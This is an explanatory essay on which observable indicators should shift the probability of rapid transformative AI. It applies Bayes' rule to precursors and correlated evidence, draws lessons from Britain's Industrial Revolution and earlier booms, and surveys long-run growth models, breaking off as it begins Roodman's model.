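# Which observable indicators should most change the probability of rapid transformative AI

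## How evidence changes the probability of a rare transformation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out this definition in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). AI has not yet caused such a change, so people who want to know whether one is close look for indicators they can observe now, such as the amount of computing power in use or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Some of these observations should change the probability a great deal, while others, including some that make headlines, should hardly change it. Basic probability theory explains the difference.

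### What counts as transformative, and what counts as rapid

Comparing AI's effects with past revolutions takes a lot of judgement, so Karnofsky added a more concrete definition. AI would quite likely qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size. It would also quite likely qualify if it could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could also qualify if they became the main driver of such a change. AI could meet these conditions without matching people at everything, so transformative AI is a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task, or most economically valuable work, at a human level.

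A transformative change is larger than readers tend to picture. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. He also distinguished the moment when a transformation becomes all but certain from the moment when most of its effects arrive, and suggested that the industrial revolution may have become all but certain by 1810. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to precipitate change on that scale. Forecasters often use a measurable proxy instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, but such a proxy may not show the change until long after the outcome is all but certain.

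"Rapid" can refer to how soon transformative AI arrives (timelines) or how quickly change unfolds once it begins (takeoff speed). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that takeoff speed now accounts for much of the disagreement about AI risk. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years' worth of progress at the old pace those fields would then make each calendar year.

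On the fast view, AI software improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months while physical technology barely changes, and then inventions that would have taken centuries arrive in months or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production. Outsiders would see physical signs earlier, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated research would speed up progress modestly, or would only keep it from stalling.

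An indicator can change the probability that transformative AI arrives soon without changing the probability that it then unfolds quickly, or the reverse. A surge in chip production, for instance, may bring the arrival date closer without settling whether AI then speeds up its own development. Suppose someone assigns a 10% probability to transformative AI beginning within some period, and a 20% probability to it unfolding quickly if it does begin. The probability of both is 10% × 20%, or 2%. Evidence that doubles either probability without changing the other doubles the result to 4%.

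Researchers disagree about whether evidence that AI will arrive early also makes a fast takeoff more likely. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later arrival. If so, evidence of early arrival is also mild evidence for a faster takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AI comes early, partly because coordination is easier while only a handful of companies are at the frontier. Because the direction of this relationship is uncertain, each indicator needs separate assessments for arrival time and takeoff speed.

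### Bayes' rule in odds form

This section uses a prior of 2%, only as an illustration. The prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of frontier AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Those leaders would start with a much higher prior.

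Bayes' rule gives the credence a person should hold afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Write H for the hypothesis that a rapid transformation is coming and E for the observation. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

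The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With a likelihood ratio of 10, odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17%.

Counting possible futures shows why the answer is not higher. Imagine 1,000 futures, 20 with a rapid transformation and 980 without. If the observation turns up in half of the 20 and 5% of the 980, it turns up in 10 futures with a rapid transformation and 49 without. Someone who has made the observation is in one of those 59 futures, and most of them have no rapid transformation because such futures were far more common to begin with.

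The philosopher James Joyce works through a real case with nearly the same numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying during 2000. Of the people who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 and raises the probability of death to 8.2%. The person very probably survived, even though being that old is strong evidence of death.

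The same evidence takes people with different priors to very different places:

| Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 2% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 18% | 46% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 36% | 68% |
| 10 | 17% | 53% | 81% |
| 50 | 51% | 85% | 96% |

People with different priors can agree on an observation's likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities, which is a good reason to argue about the ratio first. Joyce lists the circumstances in which they can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts an observation: they know the objective chances, they know how often such observations follow, or the hypothesis logically implies the observation. Nobody has frequency data on AI transformations, so most likelihood ratios in this subject are judgements, and one person may estimate 5 where another estimates 2. Sometimes,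 though, a hypothesis does logically imply an observation, or nearly does.

### Precursors, expected and unexpected

A precursor is a condition that must hold, or usually holds, before a transformation can happen. If it must hold, then every fast future contains it, $P(E\mid H)$ equals 1, and Bayes' rule shrinks to

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The new credence is the old credence divided by the probability that the precursor would appear. If the prior is 2% and the precursor had a 20% chance of appearing, its arrival raises the credence to 10%. In the picture of 1,000 futures, the precursor appears in 200, which must include all 20 fast futures. Once it has appeared, the other 800 futures are ruled out, so 20 of the remaining 200 are fast. The odds form gives the same result. The precursor appears in 180 of the 980 ordinary futures, about 18%, so its likelihood ratio is 5.4, and odds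 of 1 to 49 become 1 to 9.

The denominator should be the probability people would have given the precursor beforehand. Hindsight makes whatever happened look likely. Someone who gave the precursor 20% at the time, but now remembers giving it 60%, will raise their probability of the transformation from 2% to 3.3% when the right answer is 10%.

The formula also shows why a precursor that everyone expected barely changes the credence. If the precursor had a 95% chance of appearing, its arrival raises a credence of 2% to only 2.1%. In Joyce's medical example, severe chest pain would be much better evidence of a heart attack than shortness of breath, even if both accompanied every heart attack, because fewer people have severe chest pain.

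A precursor's failure to appear can change the probability of rapid transformation much more than its arrival does. A person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how probable the outcomes are. If a precursor's arrival would raise the credence even slightly, its failure to arrive must lower it. When the precursor is strictly necessary, a definite failure lowers the credence to zero. Real precursors are rarely strictly necessary, and they are expected by a deadline. Suppose 99% of fast futures would show the precursor by a certain year, and 90% of ordinary futures would too. Seeing it on time would raise a credence of 2% to 2.2%, while not seeing it would lower the credence to 0.2%. Continued growth in computing power may be an indicator of this sort, changing the credence little while it stays on trend and a good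 deal if it stops.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a chain of precursors to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed the steps they thought necessary, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. The precursor rule reverses this multiplication by dividing the estimate by a step's probability once that step succeeds. A reader who accepts the 0.4% and gives the next step a 50% chance therefore has to double the estimate to 0.8% when that step succeeds. Five such successes would bring it to 12.8%.

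A chain of this kind gives too low a starting probability, and too large a jump when a step succeeds, if the forecaster lists that step as necessary when some paths avoid it. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky thought there were many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which required a machine to reproduce most of what a brain does. Success at one hard step is also often a sign that the next is easier than it looked, so a forecaster who gives each step the chance it would have in isolation will get too low a probability for the whole chain.

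### Why correlated indicators do not multiply

Evidence about AI seldom comes one item at a time. Take two indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplied together they make 25, which would lift a credence of 2% to 34%. The multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent given each hypothesis: among fast futures, seeing one must leave the chance of seeing the other unchanged, and the same must hold among ordinary futures. Without that assumption the correct expression is

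$$\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H,E_1)}$$

The second fraction measures how much the new indicator adds for someone who already knows the old one. Suppose each indicator appears in 50% of fast futures and 10% of ordinary ones, but both respond to investors' enthusiasm. Once the first has appeared, the second follows in 80% of fast futures and 60% of ordinary ones, so its ratio is 80/60, about 1.3. The pair has a ratio of 5 × 80/60, about 6.7, which raises the credence to 12%. If the second indicator were a perfect duplicate of the first, it would add nothing and the credence would stop at 9%.

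Correlation across all futures taken together is no defect. If a rapid transformation tends to produce both signs, they will go together for that reason, and that is what makes them evidence. The trouble comes from a shared cause that also operates in ordinary futures. (Dependence can occasionally help, too. If ordinary futures tend to show one sign or the other but seldom both, the pair is worth more than the product.)

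Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement as strengthening the signal because the methods are independent. Yet they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest claims about dates. Optimistic forecasts can also attract funding, which observers may then cite as support for the forecasts. These warnings seem to matter more than the agreement, because a survey respondent, a bettor and a modeller who have all just watched the same product launch are drawing on the same observation.

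### Four tests for an indicator

Four tests for an indicator follow from the arithmetic: how well it distinguishes between fast and slow worlds, how early it changes, how reliably people can measure it, and how much it adds to what they already know.

An indicator's discrimination is its likelihood ratio. One practical way to judge it is by describing a slow and a fast scenario in detail and looking for the differences, as Steve Newman did in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). In the slowest scenario he could defend, AI in 2035 is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not upended anything, and it speeds up AI researchers by only a factor of two. In his fastest, AI takes over most of the innovation in AI development, and systems that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity might just appear by the end of 2028. Scores on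 mathematics and coding benchmarks keep rising in both scenarios, so a rising score alone does little to distinguish them. Newman wanted to see the gains hold up in ordinary use and spread to messy work without clear right answers, with AI agents keeping to a plan over many hours.

Indicators can be leading, moving before the change they signal, or lagging, moving only after it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it then enters products and workflows; and it later affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may well spread faster because companies can distribute software almost instantly, but some delay is likely. A researcher who predicts AGI by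 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

A lagging indicator can have an enormous likelihood ratio and still be useless as a warning. A tenfold acceleration of economic growth would convince almost everyone that a rapid transformation was under way, but too late to prepare for it. The absence of such an acceleration is much weaker evidence against a rapid transformation. On the fast view that Cotra describes, physical technology looks much as usual until very late, so one would expect ordinary economic statistics whether or not a rapid transformation was coming.

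The likelihood ratio depends on how reliably an indicator is measured. Suppose a development occurs in every fast future and in 10% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 10, but the test for it gives a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where it hasn't happened. Ordinary futures then produce a positive reading 28% of the time, and the ratio drops to 3.6. A positive reading raises a credence of 2% to 7%, whereas a perfect test would have raised it to 17%. AI benchmarks also produce false alarms. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the questions in training.

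When someone is unsure whether a precursor has appeared, they can use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. They average the credences they would hold if it had appeared and if it had not, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone who is 60% confident that the necessary precursor with the 20% chance has appeared should therefore give the transformation a probability of 60% × 10% + 40% × 0, or 6%.

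The last test is how much an indicator adds to what forecasters already expect and what other indicators already show. If forecasters have built another year of growth in computing power into their estimates, that growth should barely change them, and only a departure from the trend should. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends as a highly robust signal, while noting that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Their rating covers how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates, so a highly rated indicator can still do little to distinguish fast AI progress from slow progress.

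The opposite combination may be more awkward. Newman and the RAND reviewers agree that the most important thing to watch is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which should differ sharply depending on whether AI progress is fast or slow, and should change early. But the best evidence is AI companies' internal data, such as productivity figures and records of code changes, and Newman doubted that outsiders would be able to see it.

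## What people could have seen before the Industrial Revolution

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, so Britain between about 1700 and 1850 is a natural test of whether precursors give warning. People living then could have tracked wages, fuel prices, the number of steam engines and the spread of spinning machines, and historians have since reconstructed much of this data. Historians can also name societies that showed several of the same signs and then stagnated. The test needs these cases to estimate how often each sign appears when no transformation follows.

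### What was visible, and when

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, the economic historian Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by prices. Labour was expensive in eighteenth-century Britain and coal was cheap, so adopting machines that used more coal and capital and fewer workers was profitable for British firms, but usually not for firms elsewhere.

Both halves of this pattern appeared early. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics research website, Allen explains that London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to 200,000 in 1600 and ran short of firewood. By the end of the sixteenth century, wood fuels cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. Builders switched to houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys that could burn coal, and ships began carrying coal down the coast from Northumberland. After the Black Death, wages were high almost everywhere,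 at three or four times what a family needed for subsistence. Population growth then pushed wages back down across most of Europe and Asia, but they stayed high in Britain and the Low Countries.

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, gives the central place to coal. His estimates for England and Wales, which also appear in his column for VoxEU, cover three centuries:

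| Period | Coal energy used per year (terajoules) | Coal's share of all energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 6,930 | 11% |
| 1600–09 | 14,540 | 19% |
| 1650–59 | 39,060 | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 84,000 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 140,810 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 408,680 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689,100 | 92% |

Coal already supplied half the country's energy by 1700. Its use grew by about 1.0% a year over the next half-century, down from 1.5% in the half-century before, so someone watching for an acceleration would have had less reason to expect one in 1750 than in 1700. After 1750, growth rose to 2.2% a year and then to 2.9%.

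Coal could heat a house or a salt pan, but people and animals still did most of the mechanical work. That began to change with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. By Allen's figures, early engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) gives about 30 pounds for the Newcomen engines that preceded James Watt's and 12.5 pounds for the improved design that Watt patented in 1769. Anyone tracking engines' fuel use could have seen mechanical power getting cheaper long before steam changed the economy.

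Cotton spinning was a later and clearer sign. James Hargreaves perfected the spinning jenny in the late 1760s, and by the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 of them. France had only 900, although a French official had smuggled one into the country in 1771 and the state had supported workshops to use them. The French government also sponsored an English-style ironworks in Burgundy in the 1780s. It had ample capital and experienced English engineers, but it failed commercially because coal cost too much. These episodes are good evidence for Allen's argument, since France had access to the same machines and expertise but faced different prices.

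Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, doubts that prices explain enough, because many inventions of the period are hard to interpret as ways of saving labour. He puts more weight on a culture of useful knowledge, in which people who studied nature and people who made things increasingly learned from each other. A contemporary could have noticed this culture but would have struggled to measure it. Patents were easier to count, and inventors relied on them to recover their development costs. But a patent shows only that someone hoped to profit from an invention. Watt's steam engine patent, for example, came six decades before steam supplied as much power as water.

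Farming gave a mixed signal. Growing cities wanted meat, butter and cheese, so farmers planted more clover, beans and turnips, most of which enriched the soil and raised grain yields. But the population was also growing, and Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that farm output per head fell by about a quarter between 1750 and 1800. Three separate sets of estimates show falls of roughly 25% to 35%, the heights of soldiers and prisoners also declined, and England became a net importer of grain in the early 1790s. The national accounts compiled by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues show a rise, but they imply that Britain around 1800 produced about as much meat per head as people in China ate in 2018, so Goldstone's scepticism about them seems justified. The food supply was therefore getting worse while the number of spinning machines was growing quickly.

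### Booms that faded

Many earlier societies also grew richer and more inventive for a few decades. Goldstone introduced the term "efflorescence" for such episodes in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002). A cluster of innovations raises both population and income, but once the gains have spread through the economy, income per head stagnates for generations. His examples include Athens under Pericles, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China, the Caliphate of Baghdad, Europe in the high Middle Ages, Renaissance Italy and Holland in its Golden Age.

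Song China had the kind of heavy industry that people now associate with nineteenth-century Britain. Its ironworks produced around 125,000 tons in 1078, six times the output of 800, according to Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a Columbia University teaching resource. Waterwheels drove many of the bellows, and coal had largely replaced charcoal by the end of the eleventh century. Both the amount of iron produced and the extent of the switch to coal are uncertain. Deng (2013), in *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127*, reports modern estimates of annual iron output that range from 10,000 to 114,000 tonnes. *Chinese blast furnaces from the 10th to the 14th century* describes the switch to coal as only beginning.

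Even so, the boom was large. Registered households nearly tripled, from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. Robert Hartwell's *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* compares China's economic changes from about 750 to 1100 with Europe's from the Crusades to the eve of the French Revolution. By that comparison, China reached roughly the point from which Britain industrialised some seven centuries before Britain did, but it did not go on to industrialise.

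Income growth would have been a misleading sign in Holland. Output per head rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, about 0.9% a year, while the population grew by 37%. Britain did not sustain income growth that fast alongside a growing population until the nineteenth century. The structure of Holland's economy also changed, as services rose from 48% of output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s. But total output peaked in the 1640s, and for more than a century it was never more than 2% above that peak. Output per head in the first years of the nineteenth century was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

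Historians disagree about how near these societies came to industrialising. The California School, which includes Goldstone and Kenneth Pomeranz, holds that the most advanced parts of China were not far behind those of Europe even around 1800. Pomeranz attributes much of Britain's industrialisation to conveniently located coal and resources from the Americas. Voigtländer and Voth (2006) rate China's prospects lower in *Why England?*, which uses a mathematical model to simulate the move from farming to manufacturing under the conditions of several countries. In the model, France had a less than 25% chance of making the move faster than Britain, and eighteenth-century China had only a minimal chance of escaping the limits that population growth placed on income. The results suggest that Britain's lead was partly luck and partly predictable, but Voigtländer and Voth built the model knowing that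 Britain had industrialised first, which nobody could have known in 1750.

### How strong each sign was

Goldstone's seven faded booms allow a rough estimate of each sign's likelihood ratio. Suppose that *k* of the seven showed the sign. With so few cases, statisticians often add one imaginary case that has the sign and one that lacks it, which makes the estimated chance of finding it in a boom that fades (*k* + 1)/9. Suppose also, generously, that every society about to industrialise would show the sign. The likelihood ratio is then

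$$\frac{1}{(k+1)/9}=\frac{9}{k+1}$$

The counts below are judgements, and the ratios are upper limits.

| Sign in Britain | Visible from about | Faded booms that shared it | Highest plausible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income per head | 1700 | At least five | 1.5 |
| Better farming | 1700 | At least three | 2.3 |
| Coal as an industrial fuel | 1600 | One, Song China | 4.5 |
| Dear labour together with cheap coal | 1700 | None for certain, perhaps Song China | 4.5 to 9 |
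| An engine that turns heat into motion | 1712 | None | 9 |
| Spinning machines in their thousands | 1780s | None | 9 |

High income is a weak indicator because it was common. On the figures Goldstone uses, Britain's income per head in 1750 was within 15% of the level northern and central Italy had reached around 1450. Learning in general would be no stronger, since he lists investment in libraries and education among the usual features of a golden age. Mokyr's culture of useful knowledge was narrower and may deserve a higher ratio, but nobody has comparable measurements of it for the seven societies.

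An observer in 1750 who knew that all seven booms had faded could apply the same correction to the prior, which would put the chance that the next one would last at 1 in 9, or odds of 1 to 8. Newcomen's engine, with a ratio of 9, would raise the odds to 9 to 8, a probability of 53%. That is surely too high, because historians chose the steam engine from among Britain's many peculiarities knowing what it later did. The Church of England would also get a ratio of 9 by this method, since Britain was the only one of the eight societies that had it.

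The engine deserves more weight than the church because a mechanism connects it to growth. It freed mechanical work from the limits of muscle, wind and water. In 1750, however, it was still an inefficient pump, and few people had reason to expect that it would drive mills and locomotives. A ratio of 2 or 3 seems fairer for that date, which would put the probability at 20% to 27%. By the late 1780s, when Watt's far more efficient engines and thousands of spinning jennies were in use, a ratio of 5 or more might have been reasonable.

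Multiplying the ratios would overstate the evidence, because the indicators may share a cause. Allen argues that success in international trade made London and other cities grow, and that this growth raised wages, created the coal trade and stimulated farming. Holland's trade boom also produced high wages and commercial farming. The ratios for high income, better farming and coal multiply to about 15, but if all three had the same cause, the combined evidence is not much stronger than the evidence from coal alone.

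The signs that best distinguished Britain from other countries were poor guides to timing. Coal was much cheaper than wood in London by 1600, but anyone who took this as a sign of transformation within fifty years would have been wrong in 1600, 1650 and 1700. High wages and cheap coal may explain why Britain industrialised before France, but not why it did so in the late eighteenth century. Forecasters of transformative AI mostly want to know when it will arrive, so much of the evidence about why Britain came first is of limited use to them.

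### Why the leading economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were better informed than almost anyone else, yet Wrigley finds that all three dismissed the possibility of what people later called an industrial revolution. They reasoned that production needs labour, capital and land, and that only labour and capital can keep expanding. Land supplied food, wool, leather, timber and the wood or charcoal for smelting metal, so a growing economy would have to cultivate poorer land or work existing land harder. Either way, each additional worker or pound of capital would produce less, and growth would slow to a halt.

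Smith expected low wages and low profits in a country that had grown as rich as its soil, climate and situation allowed. Ricardo thought the fall in profits would be permanent because the laws of nature limit what land can produce. In 1798, Malthus argued that unchecked population tends to grow geometrically while food supply can at best grow arithmetically (Wrigley 2003). By then, English farm output per head had probably been falling for decades.

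History also supported the economists' view. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's book, points out that they were describing what had already happened elsewhere, most notably in the Netherlands. Given the record of earlier booms, it was sensible to assign a low prior probability to endless growth.

Wrigley explains their error in terms of energy. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and before coal almost all heat and most mechanical work depended on what plants captured in a year. Such an economy did face the limit Smith described. Making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland covering all of Britain. Coal gave Britain plant energy that had accumulated over millions of years. It first relieved the shortage of heat, and the steam engine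 then converted that heat into mechanical work.

The economists' theory therefore implied the right indicator to watch, which was how much of the economy still depended on the land. Coal supplied 61% of energy in England and Wales by the 1750s and 79% by the 1800s. Nobody had those percentages at the time, but the coal trade was conspicuous, occupying roughly half the tonnage of the merchant navy by the end of the seventeenth century. Wrigley thinks that historians, too, have concentrated on the wrong question. He argues that bursts of growth had happened before, and that the real puzzle is why this one did not end like the others.

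In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) attribute much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production, and less to faster productivity growth. People at the time could have seen signs of that decline without knowing that national income was about to accelerate.

### Why steam barely showed in national statistics

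People in the eighteenth century could not look up Britain's national income, and even modern estimates would have given them little warning. British output per head grew by about 0.18% a year between the 1700s and the 1750s, the same as its average rate since the 1270s. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, whose results Goldstone cites, estimate growth of 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% from then until 1870. If the revolution was all but certain by 1810, as Muehlhauser suggested, the clearest change in the national figures came afterwards.

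Bouscasse and colleagues see a longer build-up. They estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 2% a decade was new, but it is only 0.2% a year, which a couple of bad harvests could easily have hidden.

Some industries changed sooner. Goldstone reads the national accounts as showing that industry and services grew by almost 1.5% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, faster than at any earlier time in English history, while population growth and weak farm output held down average income. *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution* (Clark 2002) lists significant advances after 1760 in cotton, iron and steel, mechanical power, shipping and agriculture, and later in railways.

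Steam shows most clearly why an industry can change long before the national total does. Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker into contributions from different sources. Adding steam engines raises output per worker by roughly the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by the share of national income that goes to the engines' owners. Cheaper steam power also contributes, and he measured this by the resources it saved as a percentage of GDP.

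Between 1760 and 1800 steam power per worker grew by an impressive 4.3% a year. But steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income, and 0.1% of 4.3% is about 0.004%. Falling costs added another 0.005%. In total, the most famous invention of the age was adding about 0.01% a year to British labour productivity. The later figures include railways:

| Period | Growth in steam power per worker (% a year) | Steam's contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
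|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.21 |

Steam power grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, but its contribution to productivity increased almost fortyfold between the first period and the peak because steam had become a much larger part of the economy. Steam supplied 6% of the country's horsepower in 1760 and 21% in 1800. It matched water power only in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock, and it supplied about 90% of horsepower by 1870. Water power remained cheap enough for many uses until better boilers made high-pressure engines economical in textile mills in the 1840s.

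Crafts calculates that Watt's engine took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), a version of the same study, puts the peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's engine.

His method could understate steam's influence because it does not count improvements that the engine made possible in other industries. Those improvements were probably small before 1850, since inventors designed the major textile machines for other sources of power. Anyone who watched only steam would therefore have missed the first wave of change in cotton. The method also does not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, but it does explain why national productivity was such a late indicator.

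### What the comparison can tell forecasters of AI

As with steam, even very fast growth in the use of AI will have almost no effect on national productivity while AI accounts for a tiny part of the economy. This is another reason to read little into an early lack of visible economic effects. Measurements inside the industries that adopt AI first, such as cost per task or the share of work that machines do, should change sooner. They should be most informative where they test a limit that sceptics consider fixed. The classical economists considered land such a limit, and the nearest equivalent for AI may be the supply of skilled human researchers.

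AI's economic effects will probably not take as long to appear as steam's did. Steam engines' share of national income took roughly 80 years to rise twelvefold, from 0.1% to 1.2%. A technology whose share doubled every year would achieve the same rise in under four years. Crafts notes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement in computer chips, and that information technology affected productivity much faster than steam had. In *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Niall Kishtainy therefore suggests that AI's effects may arrive faster than those of earlier technologies, though perhaps not fast enough to match the most optimistic forecasts.

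Steam and AI also differ in mechanism. A steam engine could pump out the mine that supplied its coal, but it could not design a better engine. Kishtainy describes AI as a likely new method of invention, so it could speed up its own improvement. He also points out that much of the economy consists of physical work, such as cutting hair or comforting small children, which better software alone would not take over. We cannot tell from the history of steam which of these differences will matter more.

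A single success can't show how reliable any precursor is. Britain is the only country that industrialised without another to copy, and historians looked for its distinctive features after they knew the outcome. Forecasters who choose indicators for AI today can avoid this hindsight bias by writing down in advance what they expect to see and by when. They also start from a different prior. Smith and Malthus could look back on a series of booms that had all faded, whereas people today know of one that did not. Statistical models of world growth are attempts to estimate how much that should raise the odds of another lasting boom.

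## What past jumps in economic growth imply about the next one

World economic growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, with the spread of farming and with the Industrial Revolution. Several researchers have used these jumps to estimate how likely another one is, and how soon, while ignoring almost everything specific about AI. Their estimates can serve as priors, but with so few cases, they depend heavily on what each researcher assumes will stay the same from one jump to the next.

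A short forum post, *The next technological revolution could come this century*, uses a simple model in which each wait between revolutions is shorter than the last by the same factor. Roughly 290,000 years passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and farming, and 8,800 between farming and the Industrial Revolution, a wait 33 times shorter. Dividing by 33 again gives a wait of about 270 years, which would put the next revolution some 70 years from now. The post warns that two waits are too few to show whether the factor is constant.

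### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at how much the economy grew between jumps instead of how long it took. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, which dates from a revision in 2000, there are three modes of growth, each with its own fixed doubling time:

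| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of output | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

The date of 2020 looks odd because the Industrial Revolution began so much earlier. Hanson combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with the formula

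$$(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}$$

The larger *a* is, the more sudden the switch between modes. The best-fit value was 2.4 for the switch to farming but only 0.094 for the switch to industry, so industry took centuries to overtake the older mode.

The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next growth mode brings a similar increase in the growth rate, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks. The date of that transition is much less clear. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each mode's own contribution while it was dominant gives an end date of 2067 or 2075.

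Hanson also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fits the data almost as well. It splits the industrial era into a mode in which the economy doubled every 58 years and one in which it doubles every 15, and it implies that the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The two-week figure therefore depends on which curve is used. In the final version of his paper (2000), Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

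### Erdil's count of doublings

Ege Erdil, in a 2022 essay for the forecasting website Metaculus, used Hanson's counts to estimate a probability instead of a date. He assumed that the number of doublings in a phase follows an exponential distribution, which means that a phase is equally likely to end during any doubling, and he started with no opinion about how likely that is. The two finished phases lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the present one has lasted about 10, for a total of 26.4. Erdil ran a simulation, but his assumptions also lead to a simple formula. The chance that the present phase ends within the next *x* doublings is

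$$1-\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4+x}\right)^2$$

The chance of a jump within two doublings, which take about 40 years at the current pace, is 14%. Those are odds of about 1 to 6, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would make such a jump about as likely as not. Erdil judged in 2022 that the evidence from AI was far weaker than that. He also gave AI only a 65% chance of being the cause if a jump came in the next century or so, because a technology nobody has yet noticed could cause one first.

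The 14% depends heavily on the assumptions. Erdil also tried a distribution that makes very long phases more likely, which lowers the chance to about 5%. Treating Hanson's 58-year mode as a separate phase would raise the 14% to just under 20%.

### Roodman's accelerating economy

Separate modes may not be necessary at all. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random shocks, the equation is

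$$\text{growth rate}=s\,Y^{B}$$

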